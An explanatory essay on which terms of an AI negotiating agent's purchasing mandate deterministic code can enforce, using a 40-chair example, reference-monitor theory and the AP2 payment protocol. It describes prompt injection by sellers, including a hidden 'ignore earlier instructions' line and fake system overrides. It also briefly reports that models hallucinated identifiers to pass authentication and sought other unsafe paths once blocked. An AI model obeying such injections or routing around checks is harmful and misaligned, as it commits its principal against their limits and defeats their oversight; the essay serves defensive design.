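# Which terms of an AI agent's negotiation mandate can be enforced by fixed code

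## How a mandate is divided between a model and the code around it

An AI negotiating agent is software that bargains and buys on someone else's behalf. Its core is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Ordinary code around the model delivers its messages, registers its offers and places its orders.

People and firms have started to use such agents. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents built on the company's Claude models haggled for a week over the belongings of 69 employees, who then met to swap the goods. In corporate purchasing, agents already negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), and companies have yet to settle how much authority to give them. Revilla and Saenz's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* recommends expanding that authority in steps. The company starts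 with a tool that only advises its buyers, then adopts a system that can accept pre-approved clauses or adjust prices within set limits while people keep the critical decisions, and ends with a system that handles the whole negotiation "within guardrails".

Much of the vocabulary comes from agency law, the law on people who act for others. The principal is the person or firm on whose behalf the agent negotiates. The counterparty is the other side, human or AI. The mandate is the set of limits and instructions within which the agent may commit the principal. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tests negotiating agents against the duties that a human agent would owe. Every mandate in the test has a reservation value, which is the worst price the principal would accept (for a buyer, the most they would pay). The mandates also set a threshold that is better for the principal, up to which the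 agent may close a deal alone. Between the two figures, the agent must escalate, which means returning the decision to the principal.

Companies are still working out what form a mandate should take. The Financial Times reported, citing two unnamed sources, that Anthropic has been asking law firms how human representatives negotiate and has considered giving agents user-signed documents that state the agents' powers and limits. Anthropic declined to comment. This account of the report comes from The Insider's Russian-language article *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*.

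Take a firm that sends an agent to buy 40 desk chairs, with this mandate:

- Pay at most $300 a chair with all charges included, and at most $12,000 in total.
- Buy from one of three approved suppliers.
- Buy one of two permitted chair models.
- Get a warranty of at least 36 months.
- Get delivery by a date the firm has set.
- Accept no service plan that renews automatically.
- Do not reveal the price ceiling or the deadline.
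- Get good value.

The firm's reservation value is $300 a chair. It keeps that figure private because a seller who knows it has little reason to offer a lower price. It also keeps its deadline private, since a seller who knows the buyer is short of time can simply wait.

### A limit in the prompt and a limit in code

The easiest way to give the agent this mandate is to type it into the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the conversation. Anthropic did this for its office market. Claude interviewed each employee about what to sell, at what price and in what style, the answers shaped a custom prompt, and from then on the agents closed deals without going back to anyone. (A footnote adds that the company does not think real deployments should work this way.)

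A limit written in the prompt works only if the model follows it. Whenever the seller writes, the surrounding code adds the seller's message to the same text that holds the firm's instructions, and the model computes its next output from all of it. Developers can set off outside text with delimiters, label its source, or warn the model about it, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats these as useful practices that "do not create a hard security boundary". The model therefore receives "pay no more than $300" and "your purchasing manager has cleared $320" in the same input, and only its training gives the firm's sentence more weight than the seller's.

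*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of agents that can buy without asking, found that a clear policy in the prompt made every model in the study safer but did not eliminate unauthorised purchases. In a negotiation, the remaining failures matter more than their frequency suggests, because the counterparty gains from them and can look for wording that causes them.

Now suppose the firm puts the $300 limit in code as well. Before an order goes out, a short program compares its price with 300. If the price is 320, the program blocks the order. The program reads a structured record, which is the proposed deal written as named fields (supplier, chair model, quantity, price) that code can read. It doesn't receive the seller's arguments about the cost of steel, even if the model has accepted all of them.

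A deterministic check is code outside the model that gives the same yes or no for the same inputs and does not interpret free text. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains that nobody could verify the log afterwards if identical inputs could produce different verdicts. With a deterministic rule, an auditor who has the inputs can rerun it and get the original decision. A second language model that reviews the first one's purchases does not qualify, however good its judgement, because it may answer differently on another run and a seller's text can influence it too.

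Firms can put such checks in a policy engine or a transaction validator. A policy engine is software that tests each action the agent attempts against written rules before the action takes effect. A transaction validator is a check that a wallet, card issuer, payment processor or merchant runs at the point of purchase or payment. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, for instance, merchants and payment companies verify signed mandates in deterministic code.

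*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for moving enforcement out of the untrusted model and into fixed code, but the guarantee is only as good as the rule the code is given. Rules often begin as ordinary language in prompts and regulations. With a term like "all charges included", somebody has to decide which charges count. If the price field leaves out freight, the code will pass an order that should fail.

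The firm can also keep the same limit in both the prompt and the code. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes customer-service agents that work this way, because prompts alone enforce business rules unreliably. The natural-language rules on bookings and refunds stayed in the prompt, and a translation of them into Datalog, a logic language for stating rules, governed what the agents could do. The chair buyer also has reason to leave the ceiling in the prompt, since the model could otherwise infer it only from refused orders. But a model with the ceiling in its prompt can reveal it to the seller.

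### Messages and binding steps

An agent's output consists of messages and binding steps. Messages are free text for the counterparty, such as a question about delivery or an argument for a discount. Binding steps are actions that commit the principal, such as accepting an offer, signing an order or paying.

Several research environments separate conversation from dealing by design. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the agent talks through one tool, `send_message`, and deals through two others, `make_offer` and `respond_to_offer`, so every offer and acceptance is an event that a program can read. On each turn, Liu's agents produce one message and one structured action from a short list that includes proposing, accepting, rejecting and asking the user. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is a simulated market in which businesses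 send order proposals that list items, quantities and prices. A customer's agent can exchange any number of messages with a business, but it buys only by sending a payment that cites a proposal's ID.

This separation gives the check a definite place to run. If the chair agent writes "we might stretch to $340", it weakens the firm's bargaining position, but no order exists yet. When the agent then tries to accept a price of $340, the check blocks it. The agent's own offers need the same test as its acceptances, because a seller can close the deal by accepting an offer. Liu points out that a guard on binding actions does not inspect messages, so the agent could reveal the ceiling and the deadline in its first message and still pass every order check.

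Some markets don't separate the model's role from the code's so clearly. Anthropic's agents posted, countered and agreed in natural language on Slack, a workplace chat service, with no fixed negotiation protocol. If writing "it's a deal" in a chat channel commits the firm, a program can't check the price until somebody extracts it from the conversation, and the firm may already be committed by then.

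### What a seller's words can do to the model

Prompt injection is text that someone places in a message or listing so that a model will follow it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring system to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. A chair seller could hide a similar line in a product page. This can work because the model makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data, and only predicts the next small piece of text. Databases had a comparable weakness, SQL injection, until programmers adopted queries that keep a visitor's input separate from the command. David C thinks there is a good chance that language models will never get an equivalent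 fix, and warns against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase. Similarly, Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI blog post that called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker as a third party to the conversation, neither the user nor the AI. In a negotiation, that third party is the counterparty, whose text the agent must read to negotiate. David C relays a rule for limiting the damage, that a model processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party has. A negotiating agent breaks this rule if the same model both reads the seller's text and commits the buyer's money, so something outside the model has to check the commitment.

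The firm should not want to block ordinary persuasion, in which the seller gives the agent reasons to weigh without passing them off as orders from the principal. The seller might argue that steel prices have risen, that the more expensive chair will last longer, or that a five-year warranty is worth another $15. Such arguments sometimes persuade a good human buyer, and rightly so. The firm wants an agent that can change its mind about the chairs and still keep to its mandate.

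Sellers can also apply pressure through false factual claims, which an agent can't resist by careful reasoning alone. Suppose a seller writes that it is the new trading name of an approved supplier. An agent that believes this and places an order has followed its mandate as far as it could tell. To catch the lie, someone has to check a source that the seller does not control. Liu's scripted counterparties invent legal caps and say their offers are about to expire when the offers in fact keep improving. The businesses that Bansal and colleagues scripted claim restaurant awards they never won and quote fabricated reviews.

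Real attacks mix fake instructions with fake facts. The strongest injection in the same simulated market poses as an emergency system override, which is a fake instruction, and cites an E. coli outbreak at a rival restaurant, which is a fake fact. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that con artists use on people. Detecting one is then as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it. The post therefore compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some customers to mislead the worker anyway, so it uses deterministic systems to cap what any one customer can receive.

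Likewise, for the chairs, a check on the price field gives the same result whether the model accepted $320 because of a hidden instruction, a clever argument or a lie about steel, so the firm does not have to work out which it was. A lie that gets into the fields themselves is more dangerous, because the check will then use a wrong number even if it works correctly.

David C advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which an attacker who has subverted the model can do whatever they could do with direct access to its tools. For the chair buyer, that means assuming the seller's own salesperson is operating the agent, with every deterministic check still running. The salesperson would then make whatever choices the checks leave open, which are the model's residual discretion. Better rules can reduce this discretion but probably can't eliminate it. *Sapien* (2026), which presents a rule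 language that takes account of an agent's earlier actions and the data it has seen, acknowledges that there is generally no policy that allows only appropriate behaviour, because what counts as appropriate can depend on meanings that are hard to specify exactly. Its example is whether an email faithfully summarises a document. "Get good value" may be just as hard to specify, but "at most $12,000" is not. The rest of the chair mandate has yet to be sorted into limits that would hold if the seller had completely won over the model and limits that would not.

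## What makes a term decidable by code

To sort the chair mandate, it helps to write the check as a function with three inputs and two possible answers:

`check(record, history, mandate) → permit or deny`

The record holds the fields of the proposed deal, the history holds what the agent has already done, and the mandate holds the firm's figures and lists. For the chairs, part of the function would look like this:

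```
permit if  record.total / record.quantity  ≤  mandate.max_per_chair
      and  history.spent + record.total    ≤  mandate.max_total
      and  record.supplier_id  is in  mandate.suppliers
otherwise deny
```

To check the second line, the code needs a record of earlier orders. An order for 40 chairs at $290 each costs $11,600, which is within the budget. If the agent places that order twice, each order passes when checked alone, but the total of $23,200 is over budget.

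The conversation is not an input, so the seller can change the answer only by changing what goes into the record.

Researchers already build checks of this kind. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses small Python tests to check an agent's actions before they run. The tests read only the arguments of the attempted action and the state of a database. They could raise the share of tasks that agents completed, because they stopped silent errors that would have made the final result wrong. In the negotiation benchmark from *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each move consists of a decision (offer, accept or reject), a price and a message. A program can test the decision and the price. It can also apply rules that depend on earlier moves, such as a rule that a buyer who has offered $270 may not go back to $260. The benchmark has no comparable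 rule for the message.

### Four conditions

Suppose the firm has a check in place and the agent still commits it to a deal that breaks a term. Either the deal never went through the check, or the check permitted it. If the check permitted it, then either the rule in the code differs from the term, or the rule is right and one of its inputs was missing or false. Ruling out each of these failures gives four conditions for a check to enforce a term:

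1. The term is a test on named fields.
2. The facts exist when the check runs.
3. The field values come from a source that neither the model nor the counterparty can falsify, or they bind the counterparty.
4. Every route to a binding step passes through the check.

Any one of these conditions can fail while the other three hold. For example, code can't reliably enforce the ban on service plans that renew automatically if the seller's contract covers renewal only in a paragraph of prose. The contract is genuine, it exists before the firm signs, and no order can avoid the check, but the code has no renewal field to test. If it searches the paragraph for "automatically renews", it will miss a plan that "continues for successive twelve-month terms unless the customer gives notice".

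*Tether* (2026) illustrates the same problem with files. It presents a policy engine that tracks earlier actions, and one of its example rules forbids an agent to upload a copy of a certain data file unless the agent has rewritten the copy. If the agent has separate tools for copying and writing, the rule can refer to those operations directly. If the agent has one general tool that accepts any command line, each event is a string of text, and the rule only approximates what its author wanted. For contracts, the remedy is to turn the clause into a field before the check runs.

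Code can't check the actual delivery date when the agent places an order, because the goods haven't arrived yet. The arrival date is otherwise a good field to test, since it is clear and the seller can't forge it because the firm's own warehouse logs it. But while the field is empty, a check must either reject it, which blocks every order, or accept it, which tests nothing. The firm can test the promised delivery date instead, but a promise doesn't guarantee that the chairs will arrive on time.

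If the model fills in the supplier field itself and has believed the seller's lie about a new trading name, it enters the approved supplier's ID. The check finds that ID on the list and correctly applies its rule to a false input. False inputs can also occur without a dishonest seller. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes models that got past authentication checks by hallucinating user identifiers. More refined rules can increase the exposure. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that rules about the relations and timing of events can better distinguish harmful from harmless behaviour, but then depend on parts of the record that an attacker can write into.

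The firm therefore needs its own source for identity, such as its vendor register. It also needs to keep the history and the mandate where the agent can't edit them. If the agent can edit the file that holds the $300 ceiling, comparing prices with that file doesn't enforce the ceiling.

Prices and warranty lengths come from the seller, and often nobody else can supply them. They don't need an independent source if the contract binds the seller to them. A seller who signs an offer with a total of $11,600 can charge no more than that, so understating the price to pass the check would cost the seller money. This works less well for the seller's identity, because a binding promise is worth little if the buyer can't find the company afterwards.

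Finally, the code must cover every way the agent could commit the firm, including email and chat messages. Suppose the ordering tool checks everything correctly, but the agent can also use a company card in a web browser. A seller who has won over the model will ask it to use the card. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* also reports that models find other unsafe paths after a system blocks the direct one. Schneider gives a general warning in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), using the example of a rule against sending messages. A program may have many ways to send a message, some obvious and some hidden, and the rule works only if its author has found them all.

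### The reference monitor

Computer security has long used the term "reference monitor" for code that stands between an untrusted program and everything it can affect. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share one computer. It assumed that one of those people was malicious and could run any program on the machine, which is close to assuming that the seller's salesperson is operating the chair agent.

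Anderson's solution was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The code must be small enough to check by reading, because testing by attack cannot show that a system is secure. Anderson notes that every known "tiger team", a group hired to break into a system, had succeeded. Even if one had failed, the system's security would still have been unknown. Likewise, a thousand failed attempts to talk an agent past $300 do not rule out success with the next wording. But a person can read and verify a line of code that compares two numbers.

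Anderson applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but much of the operating system ran with that protection suspended, including when it handled input and output for a user's program. So the system did not always invoke the monitor. The operating system as a whole was too large to serve as the monitor, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. A language model that approves another model's purchases is even harder to verify, since nobody can test its answer to every possible text.

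The requirement that the system always invoke the monitor is now usually called complete mediation. The system must check authority for every access to every object, which is a reason to distrust saved approvals. For example, if the firm removes a supplier from its list at noon, an approval saved at 9 a.m. should not let an order through at 1 p.m.

Anderson's requirements protect the check and its position, but they don't ensure that its inputs are true. Anderson assumes that the system has positively identified every user by means outside the monitor. An air base can identify its users with guards and passwords, but in a negotiation the seller may be lying about their identity.

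### Terms that code can enforce over time

Schneider asked which rules a correctly built monitor could enforce. His monitor checks a single run of a program, step by step, and can stop the program before its next step. It can use the steps so far and the one about to be taken, but not later steps or other possible runs. For the chair agent, a run is a sequence of offers, messages, acceptances and payments.

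Write P(σ) for "the run σ obeys the rule". Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce the rule only if the following holds:

> Whenever P(σ) is false, σ has a finite beginning τ such that P is false for every run that starts with τ.

A safety property is a rule that forbids some bad thing from ever happening. A violation of such a rule happens at a definite point, and nothing that comes later can repair it.

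"Never pay above $300" is a safety property. If the agent pays $320 for a chair, nothing it does later, even getting a refund, removes that payment from the run. The monitor can therefore enforce the rule by blocking that payment.

The $12,000 budget works the same way, except that the check needs memory. Schneider describes monitors as automata, machines with a current state and a rule for which steps that state allows. Here the state is the amount spent so far, *s*, which the check gets from its `history` input. A payment of *x* is allowed if *s* + *x* ≤ 12,000, and the state then becomes *s* + *x*.

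Several monitors running together enforce all their rules at once, so the firm can write a separate check for each term. For some rules, though not all, the monitor can reject a step and let the program try another instead of halting it. The price ceiling is one of these rules, so the firm can block a $320 order and let the agent keep bargaining.

Suppose two chairs arrive broken, the firm returns them, and the mandate tells the agent to obtain the refund eventually. After 90 days of unanswered emails, the agent still hasn't violated this term, because the money might arrive on day 91. No finite run definitely violates the term, so there is never a point when the monitor should step in. The refund term is a liveness property, which requires something good to happen eventually.

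Schneider gives a similar example from electronic commerce, in which a customer has paid for a service. A monitor on the seller's system can forbid the seller to do anything else before providing the service, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing. The same gap exists on the buyer's side, where an agent that never orders a chair passes every check in the mandate.

Adding a deadline doesn't necessarily make a term enforceable. "Obtain the refund within 30 days" is a safety property, because reaching day 31 without a refund is a definite violation, but not every safety property is enforceable. Schneider's counterexample is a maximum waiting time in seconds, which a monitor can't enforce because time keeps passing even if it stops the program. The delivery date in the chair mandate has the same problem.

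The firm does better if it rewrites the term as a limit on its own agent. The rule "Do not release the payment until the warehouse has logged the chairs" forbids a step that the monitor controls. The seller may refuse to deliver on those terms.

### Monitors that can change what the agent does

Schneider's limit applies to monitors that can only stop a program or refuse a step. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied edit automata, which can also suppress a program's actions and insert actions on its behalf. They required such a monitor to be sound, meaning that the resulting run always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of runs that already obeyed the rule. They proved that edit automata can be both for some liveness properties. Monitors that can only halt a program cannot enforce these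 properties.

Part of this extra power comes from the monitor's ability to hold back an action until it has established that the run is acceptable. Code around the chair agent could hold an acceptance until the seller's signed warranty arrives. It could also send a refund request if the model fails to, which makes "eventually request the refund" enforceable. The code still couldn't enforce "eventually obtain the refund", because repayment is the seller's action and the firm's code cannot insert it. Waiting is also risky in a negotiation, since the seller's offer may expire.

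### Why secrecy is a different kind of rule

It can be hard to tell whether a message breaks the term "Do not reveal the ceiling," and neither halting nor editing directly solves that problem. For example, the agent might write, "The most we can do is $285," which may or may not reveal the ceiling.

Whether an agent reveals its $300 ceiling by naming $285 depends on what it would have written with a different ceiling. If it would have written $285 whatever its ceiling, the seller learns nothing about the ceiling from the message. If it always names a figure $15 below its ceiling, a seller who knows this can work out the $300 exactly. The two agents can produce the same run, word for word, though only the second has broken the rule against revealing the ceiling, so a function that reads only this run can't tell them apart.

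Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, developed a theory for rules like this. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if every run of the system belongs to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, so it applies to everything the system could do, taken together. The standard example is noninterference, under which secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider observes. Applied to the ceiling, it could read:

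> For any two runs in which the seller behaves identically, the seller observes the same thing, whatever the ceilings were.

If an agent's wording varies at random, the seller would have to observe the same things with the same probabilities. Every information-flow policy that Clarkson and Schneider investigated was a hyperproperty, not a property of single runs. They don't claim this for all such policies, because researchers have no agreed definition of information flow.

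Taken strictly, this rule conflicts with having a price ceiling. An agent with a $300 ceiling must refuse a chair at $310, while an agent with a $340 ceiling might accept it. The seller can learn something about the ceiling from the refusal, so the price check itself leaks a little information. Adding restrictions never breaks a safety property, but it can break secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing among them unpredictably. Restricting the program to the third option adds no new behavior, but it then always outputs the secret bit.

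Schneider observes that monitors described as preventing information flow actually enforce a stricter rule on single runs. For example, the firm could forbid free text and make the agent follow a schedule of offers that somebody wrote without knowing the ceiling. A monitor can enforce that rule, but the rule would prevent most of the negotiation. A filter that blocks messages containing "300" is less restrictive but doesn't guarantee secrecy, since the model can write "three hundred" or "$12,000 for the forty".

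### What recent work on language-model agents adds

By 2025, researchers had already built systems that enforce rules on language-model agents at run time, and two papers from 2026 connect such enforcement to this theory. *VIGIL* (2026) builds a reference monitor for agents that call tools, and it treats both the agent and the text that steers it as untrusted. Its rules cover whole sequences of actions. Because a recorded sequence is finite, the software can expand a rule about it into a plain logical formula and use an automatic solver to decide whether the formula holds. A firm could use such a rule to require that a manager's approval come before an order and that the price not change in between, which a check of the order alone could not enforce.

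*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) takes up Schneider's question, building on his result and on edit automata. It aims to give explicit boundaries for enforceability, information, feedback and decidability. Its treatment of information seems especially relevant to negotiation, because Schneider's theory assumes that the monitor's input matches what the program does, and a seller who can influence the fields has every reason to make them inaccurate.

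*Toward Safe LLM Agents* judges that runtime monitors offer the best combination of practicality and demonstrated safety gains, but that their guarantees cover only one step or a short horizon. It finds no current system that reliably makes whole tasks safe at scale by making each action safe. The evidence comes largely from tests of tool use rather than bargaining, so it is of little use for predicting how a monitor would perform against a counterparty who adapts to it over many rounds.

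### The chair mandate, sorted

The table applies the four conditions to each term. "Decidable if put into fields" means the code can decide the term once someone has turned the relevant clause into a field that binds the seller. The delivery term has two rows because the promised date and the actual arrival are different facts.

| Term | Result | What the code tests | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
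| At most $300 a chair, all charges included | Decidable | Total divided by quantity, if the seller may charge nothing beyond the total | None |
| At most $12,000 in total | Decidable | Amount already spent plus this order | None |
| One of three approved suppliers | Decidable | Supplier ID from the firm's own register | None; a name supplied by the seller would fail on the source of the value |
| One of two permitted models | Decidable | Product code that binds the seller | None |
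| Warranty of at least 36 months | Decidable if put into fields | Length in months | Named fields, while the warranty is only prose |
| Delivery date promised in time | Decidable if put into fields | Promised date | Named fields, while the promise is only prose |
| Chairs actually arrive in time | Not decidable at the time of the order | Nothing yet | Facts exist when the check runs |
| No service plan that renews automatically | Decidable if put into fields | Renewal marked yes or no | Named fields, while the clause is only prose |
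| Do not reveal the price ceiling | Not decidable | At most, whether a message contains certain words or figures | Named fields: the rule compares different possible runs |
| Do not reveal the deadline | Not decidable | At most, whether a message contains certain words or dates | Named fields: the rule compares different possible runs |
| Get good value | Not decidable | At most, a substitute such as a price benchmark | Named fields, and some of the facts are unavailable |

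Code can enforce the terms marked "decidable" in the table only if every route to a binding step passes through the check. If the agent can also buy with a card that the code doesn't check, the code can't enforce the terms in the first four rows either.

The deadline is harder to protect than the ceiling in one respect, because the agent can negotiate without naming its ceiling but usually has to ask for a delivery date. If it asks for the last acceptable day, it reveals the deadline on the order form. The firm can have it ask for an earlier date, and the seller then has to guess how much later the firm would accept delivery.

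Zhang and colleagues calculate a version of "good value" in their benchmark by measuring how much of the gap between the two sides' reservation values the agent captured. If the firm would pay up to $300 and the seller would go down to $240, a price of $255 gives the firm $45 of the $60 gap, or 75%. The researchers can calculate this because they set the seller's reservation value themselves. A real buyer's code can't calculate good value this way, because the buyer doesn't know the seller's reservation value and the seller has good reason to hide it. The figure would also leave out how comfortable the chairs are and how long they will last.

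A permitted deal can be much worse than a good one. Zhang and colleagues ran 13 language-model agents through 1,800 negotiations each. The strongest models closed nearly all the possible deals but differed in how much of the gap they captured.

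## Where the checks run and what each one can see

The chair buyer's own software could compare an order's total with $12,000 before the agent accepts the offer. The buyer could also leave the comparison to the seller, a card issuer or a program that holds the money. The arithmetic is the same in each place, but where the check runs determines which fields the code receives, which purchases it covers and who could tamper with it.

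### A policy engine on the agent's tool calls

A language model can't place an order directly. It writes a tool call, which names a function such as `accept_offer` and supplies its arguments, and ordinary software then runs the function. A policy engine checks the call before the function runs. Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine, evaluates rules written in the Rego language against any structured data a developer sends it. Cedar, a language from Amazon, is used to write rules about who may take which action on which resource, and under what conditions. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy applies Cedar rules to the tool calls agents make through Amazon's gateway.

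For the chairs, a rule could look like this:

```
allow chair_agent to call accept_offer only if
       offer.quantity      =  40
  and  offer.total_cents   ≤  30,000 × offer.quantity
  and  offer.supplier_id   is in  approved_suppliers
  and  offer.product_code  is in  permitted_models
```

The second line enforces the $300 ceiling by multiplying, because dividing the total by the quantity could introduce rounding. With the quantity fixed at 40, the same line caps the order at 1,200,000 cents, which is $12,000. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so if the firm gives the agent a second ordering tool and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent can't use that tool.

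The firm's software has to supply the history of earlier orders, and the engine can't check whether the model has copied the offer correctly. If the model types in the total, it can enter $11,600 for a $12,800 offer. A safer tool accepts only an offer's ID. Code then loads the seller's signed offer and passes its fields to the engine.

The firm runs this check itself and can give it any field the firm holds, but the check doesn't cover purchases made with a company card in a web browser.

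### Virtual cards and smart-contract wallets

A virtual card is a card number that a bank or card company issues for a limited purpose. The firm using the agent can usually set a spending cap and an expiry date, and can sometimes restrict the card to one merchant or one category of merchant. The issuer applies these limits whenever a merchant charges the card, so they still hold when the agent types the number into a web page that no policy engine monitors.

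The issuer typically sees the amount and the merchant but not the items, so it can't distinguish 40 approved chairs from 30 unapproved ones if both orders cost $11,600. This may change, because EMVCo, a technical standards body for card payments, is developing a framework that would let the parties to a card payment see what a consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Merchants, issuers and networks don't routinely exchange that information today.

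A smart-contract wallet is a program on a blockchain that holds digital money and pays it out only when its code allows. The code can cap each payment, cap the total over a period, or restrict payments to a list of addresses. It can read the recipient's address, the currency, the amount and its own record of earlier payments. But an address doesn't show who owns it, so somebody has to check beforehand that it belongs to an approved supplier. Blockchain payments are also hard to reverse, whereas a cardholder can usually dispute a charge.

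Card and wallet limits act when money moves, which can be too late for a business buyer. If the agent signs a $12,800 purchase order and the issuer then declines the card, the firm may still owe the seller the full amount.

### The fields available to each check

The remaining option is for the firm to put its limits in a digitally signed mandate. The signature shows who approved the mandate and that nobody has altered it since. Other parties to the purchase check the deal against those limits. Under AP2, Google's protocol for agent payments, the merchant checks the contents of the order, and a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment before it releases the payment credentials.

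| Field | Policy engine | Merchant under AP2 | Credential provider under AP2 | Card issuer | Smart-contract wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total price | Yes, if the firm supplies it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seller | Yes, if the firm supplies it | Knows its own identity | Yes, as payee | Yes | Address only |
| Items and quantity | Yes, if the firm supplies them | Yes | No | Typically not | No |
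| Warranty, delivery and renewal | Yes, if the firm has them as fields | Only if the checkout has fields for them | No | No | No |
| Earlier spending | Yes, if the firm supplies it | Only its own sales | Payments it handled under the same mandate | Charges to the same card | Payments from the same wallet |
| Messages in the negotiation | Only as text | Not an input to the check | No | No | No |

Checks closer to the payment have access to fewer fields but are harder to bypass. A sensible chair buyer would therefore use both a policy engine for the detailed terms and a card or wallet capped at $12,000 in case the agent bypasses the engine.

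### An AP2 purchase, step by step

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added purchases that an agent completes while the user is away. Google has since contributed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that Mastercard contributed a related framework, Verifiable Intent, and that a working group will review and develop both. According to the FIDO Alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair that group. Its work may well change the details of version 0.2.

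AP2 splits the user's authority into two signed documents. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what means, and goes to the credential provider, the merchant's payment processor and the card network, if one is involved. Either mandate can be open, setting constraints that a future deal must satisfy, or closed, authorising one particular deal.

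The user approves these documents on a Trusted Surface, a screen in a wallet, browser or other application that the parties trust to obtain consent. AP2 allows language models in every other role, but the Trusted Surface must run on deterministic code alone. Otherwise, a seller who had manipulated the model could also influence what the user signs.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out the sequence for an absent user. Applied to the chairs, it goes as follows:

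1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate from the firm's instructions.
2. The Trusted Surface shows both to the purchasing manager, authenticates the manager and signs the documents once the manager consents. Both contain the agent's public key, so only the holder of the matching private key can use them.
3. The manager leaves. The agent deals with the merchant and assembles an order.
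4. The merchant signs a checkout that states the final items and total.
5. The agent prepares a closed version of each mandate for this checkout and signs both with its private key.
6. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, which tests one against the other and returns a payment token.
7. The agent sends the token and both Checkout Mandates to the merchant, which runs its own tests and starts the payment.
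8. The payment processor verifies the Payment Mandates that came with the token, and the parties issue signed receipts.

If the manager is present at the end, the Trusted Surface shows them the finished deal and they approve the closed mandates directly, so the constraints are unnecessary.

Cryptographic hashes link the documents. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different hash. Both closed mandates contain the hash of the checkout that the merchant signed. If somebody replaces that checkout with one for different chairs, the hashes no longer match and the payment should fail. Another hash ties each closed mandate to its open one. The checkout hash shows that everyone is dealing with the same checkout, but not whether that checkout is a good deal or even permitted. The constraints have to establish that.

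### Who tests which constraint

AP2 defines ten constraint types:

| Constraint | What the code tests | Who tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | The merchant is on the list | Merchant |
| Line items | The order contains acceptable items in the required quantities and nothing else | Merchant |
| Amount range | The payment is in the right currency, at or below a maximum and above any minimum | Credential provider |
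| Allowed payees | The recipient is on the list | Credential provider |
| Allowed payment instruments | The card or account is on the list | Credential provider |
| Allowed payment initiation providers | The company that starts the payment is on the list | Credential provider |
| Agent recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last use, and any limit on the number of uses still holds | Credential provider |
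| Budget | This payment plus earlier ones under the mandate stays within a total | Credential provider |
| Reference | The payment belongs to the open Checkout Mandate that the user signed | Credential provider |
| Execution date | The payment falls within a set period | Credential provider |

A card network that takes part must also test the payment constraints.

The merchant, who is the buyer's counterparty, checks the constraints on its own order. When a seller who isn't on the chair buyer's list receives a mandate, that seller has to run the code that would reject the sale. AP2 requires the merchant to use deterministic code, but the buyer can't inspect that code or see whether it ran. From the buyer's side, a check on the seller's computer fails Anderson's requirement that the check be tamperproof.

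The firm can fix this for its supplier list by repeating the list as "allowed payees" in the Payment Mandate, where the credential provider tests it. The firm can't do the same for the items, because the credential provider receives the hash of the checkout but not its contents, partly to protect the buyer's privacy.

The ceiling of $300 a chair depends on both the credential provider and the merchant. None of the ten constraints limits the price of a single item, so the firm has to combine a maximum payment of $12,000 with a line-item requirement for 40 chairs. The credential provider checks the maximum, and the merchant checks the quantity. A dishonest merchant could sign a checkout for 30 chairs at $12,000 and ignore the failed quantity check. The credential provider would see only a permitted payee and a permitted amount, and the firm would pay $400 a chair.

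This cheating leaves evidence. The merchant has signed the checkout, so anyone who later obtains the documents can recompute the hash and rerun the test that the merchant skipped. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes the mandates as a durable record of consent. That evidence should discourage an established supplier, which has a reputation to protect and could lose the dispute, but it does much less to deter a seller who disappears with the money. AP2 leaves the procedure for resolving disputes and the rules on keeping evidence to other agreements.

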